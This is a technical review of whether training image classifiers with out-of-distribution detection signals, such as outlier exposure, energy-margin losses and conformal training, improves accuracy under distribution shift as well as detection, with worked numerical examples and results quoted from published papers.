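# Does Training Networks with Out-of-Distribution Detection Signals Improve Robustness as Well as Reliability?

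## The claim, its terms and its measures

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It usually does well on new inputs from the same distribution as its training set, called in-distribution (ID) data. In use, it also receives photographs from other cameras, scenes in bad weather and objects that belong to none of its classes, and it labels them all, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts to flag such inputs. Most methods compute a single number from the network, called a detection score, and compare it with a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "OOD detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

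An out-of-distribution detection score is normally computed from a trained classifier without changing it. Some researchers also use the score in training. The claim is that this makes the network classify unfamiliar data more accurately, as well as flag more of the inputs it should refuse to label.

The claim combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Feedback might improve detection, meaning the separation of known classes from unknown ones. It might improve ID accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly. It might also improve shifted accuracy, the share it labels correctly when the inputs look different but still belong to known classes. Shifted accuracy measures robustness. Detection belongs with reliability, which is how well a network's confidence, or its decision to reject an input, indicates whether its answer should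 be trusted.

### A car in snow and a deer

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a driving system trained only on images of sunny weather. A car in snow is a covariate shift, because the image looks different but the correct label is the same. A deer in the road is a semantic shift. The system has no class for deer, so any label it gave would be wrong, and it should reject the image. Sensor noise, the change from handwritten to typewritten characters and the change from photographs to cartoons are also covariate shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes all three as label-preserving.

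The model's output for the snowy car should be the same as in sunshine, and just as confident, but for the deer the output should change and its confidence should drop. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace the conflict to the training objectives. Detection methods encourage high uncertainty on unseen data, while methods for generalising across shifts encourage confident and stable predictions on it. Both images are unseen data, so a score that measured only distance from the training set would flag the car along with the deer. That would be a mistake, because the car belongs to a known class.

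### The scores

For each input x, a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Maximum softmax probability, the score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is simply the largest of these probabilities. A low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy,

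$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

which tends to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A made-up classifier with three classes shows how the two differ.

| Logits | Top probability | Energy | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | −4.07 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | −1.79 | 1 |
| (4, 3.5, 3.5) | 0.45 | −4.79 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.74 | −2.31 | 1 |

An input with logits (1, 0.5, 0.5) looks stranger than one with logits (4, 1, 0) on both scores, because its top probability is lower and its energy is higher. Adding 3 to each of its logits gives (4, 3.5, 3.5). This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division, but lowers the energy by exactly 3. By energy, the input now looks more familiar than (4, 1, 0), although its top probability is still less than half as large. The network chooses class 1 in all three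 cases.

Liu and colleagues use this to argue against the softmax score. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit (for the first row, −4.07 + 4 = −0.07). Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel and some of the signal is lost. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gave one CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, which are too close to tell the two apart. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

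Detection can improve without any change in accuracy. On a single CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with an energy score and cut the share of unknown-class images that went undetected from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six test sets. The network's error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 5.16% because its weights had not changed.

A third score uses the network's internal features in place of its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the activations h(x) of the next-to-last layer, average them over the training examples of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score of a new input is

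$$M(x) = \max_c \, -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, a distance that discounts directions in which the features normally vary a lot. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, the formula alone caught 54.51% of the unknown images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones. Lee and colleagues reached 96.42% only after they added a small perturbation to each input and combined scores from several layers, with weights they fitted on validation samples.

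Scores of this kind cannot use features that the classifier had no reason to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance. Logit scores have a related weakness. They measure uncertainty about which known label fits, which Li and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A blurry photograph of a known class can produce the first kind of uncertainty without the second.

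Nonconformity scores come from statistics and have a longer history. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, define a nonconformity measure as a function that measures how unusual an example looks relative to previous examples. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) gives a very simple one, the absolute difference between a new value and the average of the old ones. The score means little on its own, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes, so the user has to rank it against the scores of other examples. Suppose 4 of 99 held-out calibration examples score at least as high as the new one. The new example then has a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. Conformal prediction uses such ranks to give predictions a guaranteed error rate. Some papers use a conformity score instead, which is higher for more typical examples.

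Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, argue that any detection score can serve as a nonconformity score. A detection score applies to an input alone, whereas in classification a nonconformity score often applies to an input together with a candidate label, so the same photograph can seem typical when labelled "car" and unusual when labelled "truck".

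### The measures

ID accuracy and shifted accuracy both measure the fraction of inputs whose largest logit belongs to the true class, but on different data. Detection needs other measures because it depends on whether the score separates ID from OOD inputs.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, the tester varies the detector's threshold across its full range and plots the share of ID inputs it accepts against the share of unknown-class inputs it accepts by mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random unknown-class input, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In one of their experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of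 91%, which is far too high for inputs that contain no digits. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

FPR95 is the share of unknown-class inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs and reject the other 5%. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR95 and AUROC can rank scores differently. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the energy score had a better FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score (33.01% against 37.08%) but a worse AUROC (91.88% against 93.27%).

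Papers also define FPR95 differently. Novello and colleagues treat unknown-class inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of unknown inputs and measure the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. Their figure is not comparable with the usual FPR95. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example that when a model assigns some label a probability of 0.3, that label should be correct about 30% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes by sorting predictions into equal-width confidence bins, taking the gap between average confidence and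 accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a bin has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.94, and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.14.

A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. One that gave every class a probability of 0.1 on a balanced ten-class test would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the classes apart. This is a reason to also report proper scoring rules, which respond both to calibration and to how concentrated the predicted probabilities are. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports two, the Brier score and the negative log likelihood. Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. In the table above, the last row is the first row with every logit halved, which lowers confidence from 0.94 to 0.74 but leaves the chosen class unchanged.

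Bai and colleagues reported the accuracies and the detection measure together for WOODS, an earlier method that trains a detector on unlabelled deployment data. They ran it on a mixture of handwritten digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Detection was almost perfect, with an FPR95 of 0.194%, and ID accuracy was 97.88%, but accuracy on the corrupted digits was 88.10%. This gap of nearly ten points between the two accuracies can't be seen from FPR95 and ID accuracy alone.

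Even together, these three measures don't show whether the detector rejects shifted inputs from known classes. Bai and colleagues define shifted accuracy using the class with the largest logit, whether or not the detector would have accepted the input, and FPR95 counts only unknown-class inputs. A system that rejected every car in the snow could therefore score very well on all three.

### Scoring a finished network, or changing its weights

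All the scores above are computed on a network that has already been trained. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, argues against retraining because the supply of possible outliers is endless, retraining on them takes a lot of computation, and a network that had to both classify and detect well might need to be much larger. A detector that doesn't change the predicted class cannot affect accuracy. The claim about robustness applies only when training uses the score, or the goal of detection behind it, to change the weights, which can be done in several ways.

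The most direct is a loss on outliers. Zhang and colleagues write the general form as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy classification loss on labelled training data. The second penalises the network for treating outliers as in-distribution, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In outlier exposure, a widely used version, the penalty pushes the softmax output on outliers towards equal probability for every class.

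Training can also apply a loss directly to the score. Liu and colleagues penalise ID inputs whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another, and the penalty is the squared distance to the margin. With illustrative margins of −5 for ID inputs and −2 for outliers, an ID input with logits (4, 1, 0) has energy −4.07 and incurs a penalty of 0.93², or about 0.86. An outlier with energy −1.79 incurs no penalty because its energy is above −2.

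That penalty does not depend on the correct class. In principle, a network could satisfy it by raising all the logits of familiar inputs together and lowering all the logits of outliers together, without changing any decision. In practice, the logits come from shared weights, so training on the energy also changes the features that classification depends on. The dispute is over whether that change helps. Liu and colleagues found that ID error fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.16% to 4.87% (their text has 4.98%), and rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, from 24.04% to 24.58%. Their main comparison does not report shifted accuracy, so it cannot settle the disputed part of the claim.

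Data selection uses the score to choose which examples enter the next round of training or go to a human for labelling. The score adds no term to the loss, so any effect on accuracy comes from the change in training examples.

Adaptation after deployment updates the network's weights using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual form, test-time adaptation, as training the network to make more confident, less spread-out predictions on shifted data. A loss on outliers does the reverse. Raising confidence is right for the snowy car but wrong for the deer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, designers can include the score in the reward.

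### What papers mean by "robustness"

Many papers use the term "OOD robustness" when they have measured only detection. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) is an example. It starts from the need to verify the robustness of networks in safety-critical uses and discusses improving it. The study compares three methods for separating in-distribution from OOD inputs, on four network architectures, and finds that outlier detection improves with the quality of the model. That result is useful, but it doesn't support the claim about feedback, which is that training with detection signals improves the classifier.

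"Robust" has other meanings in the same literature. Lee and colleagues call their method more robust because it holds up when training labels are noisy or training samples are few. *Inductive Conformal Out of distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* applies the word to the detector, because judging from a single example can produce many false alarms. Adversarial robustness means correctly classifying inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered. Lee and colleagues also flag such inputs, but that is detection rather than adversarial robustness.

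The meaning of "OOD" also varies, sometimes within a single table. In "OOD accuracy" it refers to known classes under shifted conditions, like the car in the snow, while in "OOD detection" it usually refers to unknown classes, like the deer. The quickest way to check a paper is to look at its test data. If the data contain no shifted inputs with known-class labels, the paper has not measured shifted accuracy, regardless of its title.

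## The case for training with outliers

A classifier trained only on its known classes learns to tell them apart, but it is not penalised for being confident about other inputs. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with three clusters of points in a plane. A softmax classifier separates the clusters well but is also very confident about points far from all three. Du and colleagues argue that training with outliers would give the network a more compact boundary, which encloses the known classes as well as separating them.

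A compact boundary would help detection, but it does not obviously explain why the network should label known classes more accurately. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who devised the Mahalanobis score.) Images of different things share textures and fine patterns that people barely notice, and a network may learn to use some of these to identify a class. If the same patterns occur in outliers, and the network is trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers, it has to stop relying on those patterns.

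### One training step with each loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde{x})\Big]$$

Here p_k is the softmax probability of class k, and y is the true class. The second term is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images.

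In each step, the network processes a batch of labelled images and a batch of outliers, and the optimiser changes the weights to reduce the combined loss. Suppose an outlier produces the logits (4, 1, 0), which give class 1 a probability of 0.94. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) gives the slope of the outlier term with respect to each logit as p_k − 1/K, so the three slopes are 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32. If the step acted directly on the logits instead of on the shared weights, with λ at 0.5 and a step size of 1, the logits would become (3.70, 1.14, 0.16) and the top probability would fall to 0.90.

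A labelled image of class 1 with the same logits has a slope of only −0.06 on its top logit, because the network already classifies it well. Even at half weight, the outlier's slope is almost five times as steep. Regmi wants the classification term to dominate, and therefore rescales the features to limit their length, which should reduce overconfidence on both kinds of image.

Written out, the energy-margin loss of Liu and colleagues is

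$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(\tilde{x}))^2\big]$$

They add it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, states that ID inputs belong below m_in and outliers above m_out, so m_in has to be the lower of the two. Liu and colleagues list candidates of −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, so the labels appear to be swapped. With the printed margins, an ID image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without incurring a penalty.

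With the illustrative margins used earlier, −5 and −2, the outlier with logits (4, 1, 0) has an energy of −4.07 and a penalty of 4.27. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the logits would lower each one by an amount proportional to its class probability, giving (3.61, 0.98, −0.01) and an energy of −3.71. Outlier exposure instead lowered the largest logit and raised the other two. The energy penalty is zero once an outlier's energy reaches −2, even if the network is almost certain of its class, as it would be with logits (1.9, −10, −10).

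Both methods need a collection of outliers. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), the method of Du and colleagues, makes its own from the network's features. They keep a queue of recent next-to-last-layer features for each class, and use it to estimate the class means and a shared covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis score. At each step they draw random points from the resulting Gaussian distributions and keep only very unlikely ones, which lie near the edge of a class. The last layer turns each point into logits, from which they compute an energy. With φ as a small learned function of the energy, the added loss is

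$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E)})\big]^{*} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E)})\big]$$

The asterisk marks the term for virtual outliers. These points never pass through the earlier layers, so that term acts directly only on the last layer and φ. The loss is lower when outliers have positive energy and ID inputs have negative energy. If φ left the energy unchanged, a virtual outlier with an energy of −1.79 would add 1.95 to the loss, while an ID input with an energy of −4.07 would add 0.02.

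### What the original papers measured

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that training with outliers would have a negligible effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning their ordinary CIFAR-10 network with outliers for ten epochs raised its error only from 5.16% to 5.27%, while FPR95 fell from 34.94% to 9.50%. (They treat outliers as the positives, as Novello and colleagues do, so these FPR95 figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.) When they trained a network with outliers from the start, the error was 4.26%, nearly a point lower than without them. They still used fine-tuning in most experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

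They also measured calibration on tests where half the images were outliers. They counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, since none of the known classes was correct. Training with outliers cut the root-mean-square calibration error for CIFAR-10 from 19.4% to 9.3%, with the softmax temperature tuned in both cases. Lower confidence on the outliers could account for the entire drop, so the result doesn't show that confidence matches accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a car in the snow.

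With the energy-margin loss, ID error changed slightly (down on CIFAR-10, up on CIFAR-100) and detection improved greatly. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reached an average FPR95 of 3.32%, against 8.53% for outlier exposure. Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, where a network both locates and labels objects. With Berkeley DeepDrive, a set of driving scenes, as the known data, mean average precision went from 31.2% to 31.3%. FPR95 on unknown objects from MS-COCO images fell from 60.06% with the plain energy score to 44.27%.

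Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure accuracy on shifted data, and the main comparisons by Du and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues don't report it. They mostly claim to preserve classification accuracy while improving detection. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) make a weaker claim in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their variant penalises the gap between average confidence and training accuracy, and they say it detects outliers "without compromising much of its classification accuracy".

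### Evidence that outliers help classification

Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim and test it. Their theory starts from a linear classifier with two features: a desirable one, which really indicates the class, and a pattern that outliers share. If both features have a weight of 1, the classifier gives an outlier with feature values (0, 2) a probability of 0.88 for the positive class, but the training target for an outlier is 0.5. The slope of the loss for each weight is the difference, 0.38, times the feature value, which is 0 for the desirable feature and 0.76 for the shared one. An outlier with values (0, −2) gives the same slopes. Training on these outliers therefore shrinks the weight on the shared feature and leaves the weight on the desirable one unchanged.

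This depends on Lee and colleagues' assumption that the desirable feature averages zero in outliers and varies little. An outlier with values (2, 0) would shrink the useful weight instead, so a truck might be a poor outlier for a car classifier.

For ordinary training, their loss is the same as the outlier exposure loss, though they give it a different name. They trained with it on different amounts of labelled data and averaged accuracy over five runs.

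| Known classes | Labelled images | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 65.44% | 72.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 94.46% | 95.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 24.41% | 26.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 74.87% | 76.30% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 100 | 37.90% | 42.18% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 9,894 | 86.93% | 87.88% |

The comparison is fair in that both networks trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size. The network trained with outliers still did better, even though outliers filled half of each of its batches and it therefore processed fewer labelled images.

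There is also a weakness. Lee and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy that each network reached during training, which amounts to choosing the stopping point on the test set. I would not put much weight on a gain of under a point from such a procedure if it stood alone, but the CIFAR-10 result

 agrees with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who also cut the error by nearly a point when they trained with outliers from the start.

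The gains fit the idea that outliers reduce overfitting, since most are larger when labelled data are scarce. They disappear when each image gives the network too little to learn from. On a set of ten dog breeds, with all the training data, accuracy fell from 75.77% to 75.17% at 64 by 64 pixels but rose from 81.22% to 83.16% at 160 by 160. Other remedies for overfitting can do more. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of labelled images, cut the CIFAR-10 error from 5.54% to 4.11%, while outliers alone cut it to 4.80%. Adding outliers to mixup lowered the error further, to 3.88%.

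Lee and colleagues also tested adversarial robustness. In adversarial training, an attack alters each image to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered version. Lee and colleagues altered the outliers in this way too. They acknowledge that Augustin, Meinke and Hein had proposed a practically identical method in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), but to curb overconfidence under attack rather than to improve classification. The baselines below are standard adversarial training and TRADES, a version that balances errors on unaltered images against errors near the class boundary. PGD and CW are two attacks, and AutoAttack combines several strong ones.

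| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unaltered | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.48% | 49.92% | 50.80% | 48.29% |
| The same with outliers | 86.63% | 56.77% | 52.38% | 49.98% |
| TRADES | 85.24% | 55.69% | 54.04% | 52.83% |
| The same with outliers | 86.76% | 59.66% | 55.71% | 54.63% |

The gain of nearly seven points against PGD shrinks to 1.7 against AutoAttack. CutMix, which pastes patches of one labelled image into another, did almost as well without outliers, with accuracies of 52.35% against CW, 49.05% against AutoAttack, and 89.35% on unaltered images. Outliers helped more on the ten ImageNet classes, where they raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.34% to 53.83%.

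The argument extends to wrong labels in the training data, which a network that can memorise anything will also memorise. When Lee and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, an ordinary network learned every training example, while the training error stayed high for the network trained with outliers. This shows resistance to memorising, but it can't show better accuracy, because random labels give a network nothing correct to learn. Wei and colleagues claim directly, in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, that adding images from outside the known classes can make a network more robust to wrong labels.

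### Which outliers work

The variety of the outliers used in training matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100 and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The area was 78.5% with outliers from ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, after which more classes barely helped. Cutting their large collection of web images to 50,000 made almost no difference.

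Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, offer an explanation for why training on more varied outliers can help. Many possible detectors fit a given set of outliers, and some of them fail badly on other kinds. Adding a new kind to the training set rules out some of these detectors, so the worst one remaining is no worse than the worst one before. The proof concerns an upper bound on detection error. It doesn't guarantee that any particular detector improves, and it doesn't cover classification accuracy. Because varied outliers are hard to collect, Yao and colleagues create new ones by blending pairs of outliers, assuming that a blend belongs to neither original class.

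Artificial outliers have a mixed record. Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, but the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting new outliers. Images from a generative network raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, whereas real images lowered it to 11.8%. VOS, by Du and colleagues, avoids the difficulty of generating images by sampling features, and it beat the generative method in their tests.

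Outliers that resemble the known classes are a harder test of the compact boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues took a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, exposed it to ImageNet outliers, and tested whether it could reject 69 other kinds of scene. FPR95 was 87.3% before exposure and 87.5% after. It should have fallen if the boundary had tightened in every direction, so exposure seems to have tightened it only in some.

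For classification, the best outliers look like the training data without containing its classes. In the CIFAR-10 test with 2,500 labelled images, Lee and colleagues got 68.56% accuracy with house numbers as outliers, 70.08% with Simpsons characters and 72.49% with web photographs. They picked the photographs using a form of detection score. They trained a classifier with an extra "outlier" class and kept the images it assigned to that class most confidently. They concede that it is hard to predict whether a given set of outliers will help.

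Regmi designs outliers to stop a network from relying on the background to classify an image. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Regmi alters the pixels that most affect the correct logit, which destroys the bird but largely keeps the background, and trains the network to be uncertain about the result. In principle, this should also help the network classify a water bird photographed on land, since it would no longer rely on background alone.

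### From attacks and wrong labels to covariate shift

None of the classification gains that Lee and colleagues reported were on covariate-shifted images. Their attacks change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, in whatever direction does the most damage. Snow changes many pixels by much more, but those changes are not chosen to mislead the network. Protection did not fully transfer even from one kind of attack to another. When they increased the weight on outliers from 1 to 5, accuracy under PGD rose from 57.45% to 59.48%, but accuracy under CW fell from 52.65% to 51.24%. They attribute this to the outliers containing many of the features PGD exploits and few of those CW exploits.

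The same condition would apply to weather. Suppose that training with outliers has reduced the two-feature classifier's weight on the shared feature from 1 to 0.1, and that a positive score means "car". If snow leaves a car with feature values (1, −1.5), its score rises from −0.5 to 0.85, so the network now classifies it correctly. If fog instead blurs the desirable feature and leaves the shared one intact, giving (−0.2, 1), the score falls from 0.8 to −0.1 and the network now misclassifies the car. The numbers are invented, but both outcomes are possible under the theory, and finding out which is more common requires testing on labelled images of real snow and fog.

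Resistance to wrong labels is even weaker evidence of robustness to distribution shift, because a network can avoid learning errors in its training set without getting any better at recognising a car in unfamiliar conditions.

The definition of an outlier can also conflict with robustness more directly, by including the shifted images themselves. To choose λ, Hendrycks and colleagues used validation outliers that included training-class images with speckle noise or inverted colours. A speckled picture of a truck still shows a truck, yet this procedure favours networks that assign it low confidence. Yao and colleagues define OOD inputs as everything outside the space of ID inputs, which could include the car in the snow. If the training outliers include such images, the loss pushes the network towards giving "car" the same probability as every other class.

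## The case for putting conformity scores into the training loss

Training with outliers requires choosing what counts as an outlier. Conformal prediction avoids this choice because it compares each new input only with ordinary examples held back from training. For each input, it gives a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the correct one. Several groups have tried to build this procedure, or the scores behind it, into training.

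### Ten calibration scores

The procedure needs a trained classifier and a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. The user computes a nonconformity score for the true label of each calibration example. A simple score is one minus the probability that the network gives to that label, so a confident correct answer scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1. Suppose ten calibration images have these scores:

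0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58, 0.83

If the sets should contain the true label at least 80% of the time, the threshold is the ninth-smallest score, because 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. That score is 0.58, so the prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores 0.58 or less, that is, every label with a probability of at least 0.42.

| Probabilities (car, truck, bus) | Prediction set |
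|---|---|
| (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) | car |
| (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) | car, truck |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | empty |

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score for its true label is then equally likely to take any of eleven ranks, so the chance that it falls within the threshold is 9/11, or about 82%. Ten scores are too few for a 95% target, because the required rank is 11, so the set would have to include every class.

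This coverage is an average over all inputs. In *Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning*, Einbinder, Romano and colleagues (2022) imagine a population in which 90% of examples are blue and the rest are red. Prediction sets that always contain the right label for blue examples and never for red ones still have 90% coverage. The guarantee also requires the calibration and new images to be exchangeable, so it doesn't apply if the calibration images all show sunny weather and the new one shows snow.

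### Why train with the score

Calibration sets the threshold but does not improve the classifier's probabilities. A poor classifier can still reach its coverage target, but only by producing large sets of labels that barely narrow down the answer. In *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021) compared four conformal methods on CIFAR-100 with a coverage target of 99%. The average set had 10.63 labels with the best method and 19.22 with the worst. Stutz and colleagues argue that the network could do better if training prepared it for the conformal step instead of only minimising the cross-entropy loss.

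The argument against putting conformity scores into the training loss is the cost of training. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that applying conformal prediction to existing models becomes more valuable as training gets slower and more expensive.

Colombo and Vovk (2020), in *Training conformal predictors*, tested the idea on a very small scale, using a two-class digit problem and a model with one adjustable parameter. Choosing the parameter to minimise the sum of the p-values of false labels gave better conformal predictors than choosing it to minimise the prediction error, and the prediction error remained reasonable.

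### Training for smaller sets

Stutz and colleagues extended this to deep networks by simulating conformal prediction within every training batch. They use half of the batch to compute a threshold τ and the other half to form prediction sets. A label is either in a set or not, which gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so they replace membership with a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The basic loss is

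$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\!\left(\frac{p_k(x)-\tau}{T}\right)-1\right)\right]$$

p_k is the probability of class k, σ is the sigmoid function, and T controls how gradually it rises. The sum approximates the number of labels in the set, and subtracting 1 avoids penalising sets with a single label. With τ at 0.42 and T at 0.1, the image with probabilities (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) has memberships of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.03. Their sum is 1.25, so its penalty inside the expectation is 0.25. The image with probabilities (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) has a penalty of 0.03.

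The set-size penalty uses true labels only through τ, which depends on the probabilities that the network gives to the true labels in the calibration half. If these probabilities rise, τ rises and the sets shrink, but if the network becomes confident in wrong labels, τ falls and the sets grow. Stutz and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to train through the calibration step, which an earlier method by Bellotti did not do. They can also add a loss that favours sets containing the true label and penalises particular confusions, for example between two diseases.

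After training, they discard the thresholds and recalibrate on new held-out data, which restores the coverage guarantee. They report that networks trained this way consistently gave smaller prediction sets than ordinary networks at the same coverage target.

A prediction set can shrink without accuracy improving. If training changed the probabilities of the ambiguous image from (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) to (0.60, 0.33, 0.07), its set would shrink from two labels to one at the same threshold, but the predicted class would still be "car". Stutz and colleagues mainly measure set size, so their central result is about reliability.

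### Training for honest scores

Einbinder and colleagues aim for better probabilities rather than smaller sets. Their score adds up the class probabilities from the largest down to that of the true label, then subtracts a random fraction of the last one. They call it a conformity score, although higher values mean stranger examples. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first class is correct, the score falls at random between 0 and 0.6; if the second, between 0.6 and 0.9; and if the third, between 0.9 and 1. When the probabilities are right, these cases occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

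Overconfidence makes the scores uneven. If the network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 but is correct only 60% of the time, 40% of the scores fall between 0.99 and 1. Einbinder and colleagues penalise the largest gap between the observed distribution of scores and an even one. In this example, 60% of the scores are below 0.99, while an even distribution would put 99% there, so the gap is 0.39. They compute this penalty on one part of the training data and cross-entropy on the other.

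They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with random erasing, which makes the erased images very hard to recognise. In the main comparison, a fifth of the images in each of the training, calibration and test sets had this corruption. "Early stopping" means keeping the version of the network with the best accuracy on separate validation data.

| Training loss | Coverage, intact / erased | Labels per set, intact / erased | Accuracy, intact / erased |
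|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, full training | 90% / 90% | 1.41 / 5.95 | 81% / 35% |
| Cross-entropy, full training | 92% / 84% | 3.30 / 4.43 | 68% / 43% |
| Conformal, early stopping | 90% / 87% | 1.41 / 6.09 | 81% / 35% |
| Cross-entropy, early stopping | 92% / 81% | 1.50 / 5.05 | 82% / 36% |

With full training, the conformal loss raised accuracy on intact images by 13 points. Early stopping gave the ordinary network the same benefit, so the gain seems to come from less overfitting, not from conformal scores specifically. On erased images, the conformal loss did not raise accuracy with either full training or early stopping. It improved coverage there by producing larger prediction sets, with about six of the ten possible labels.

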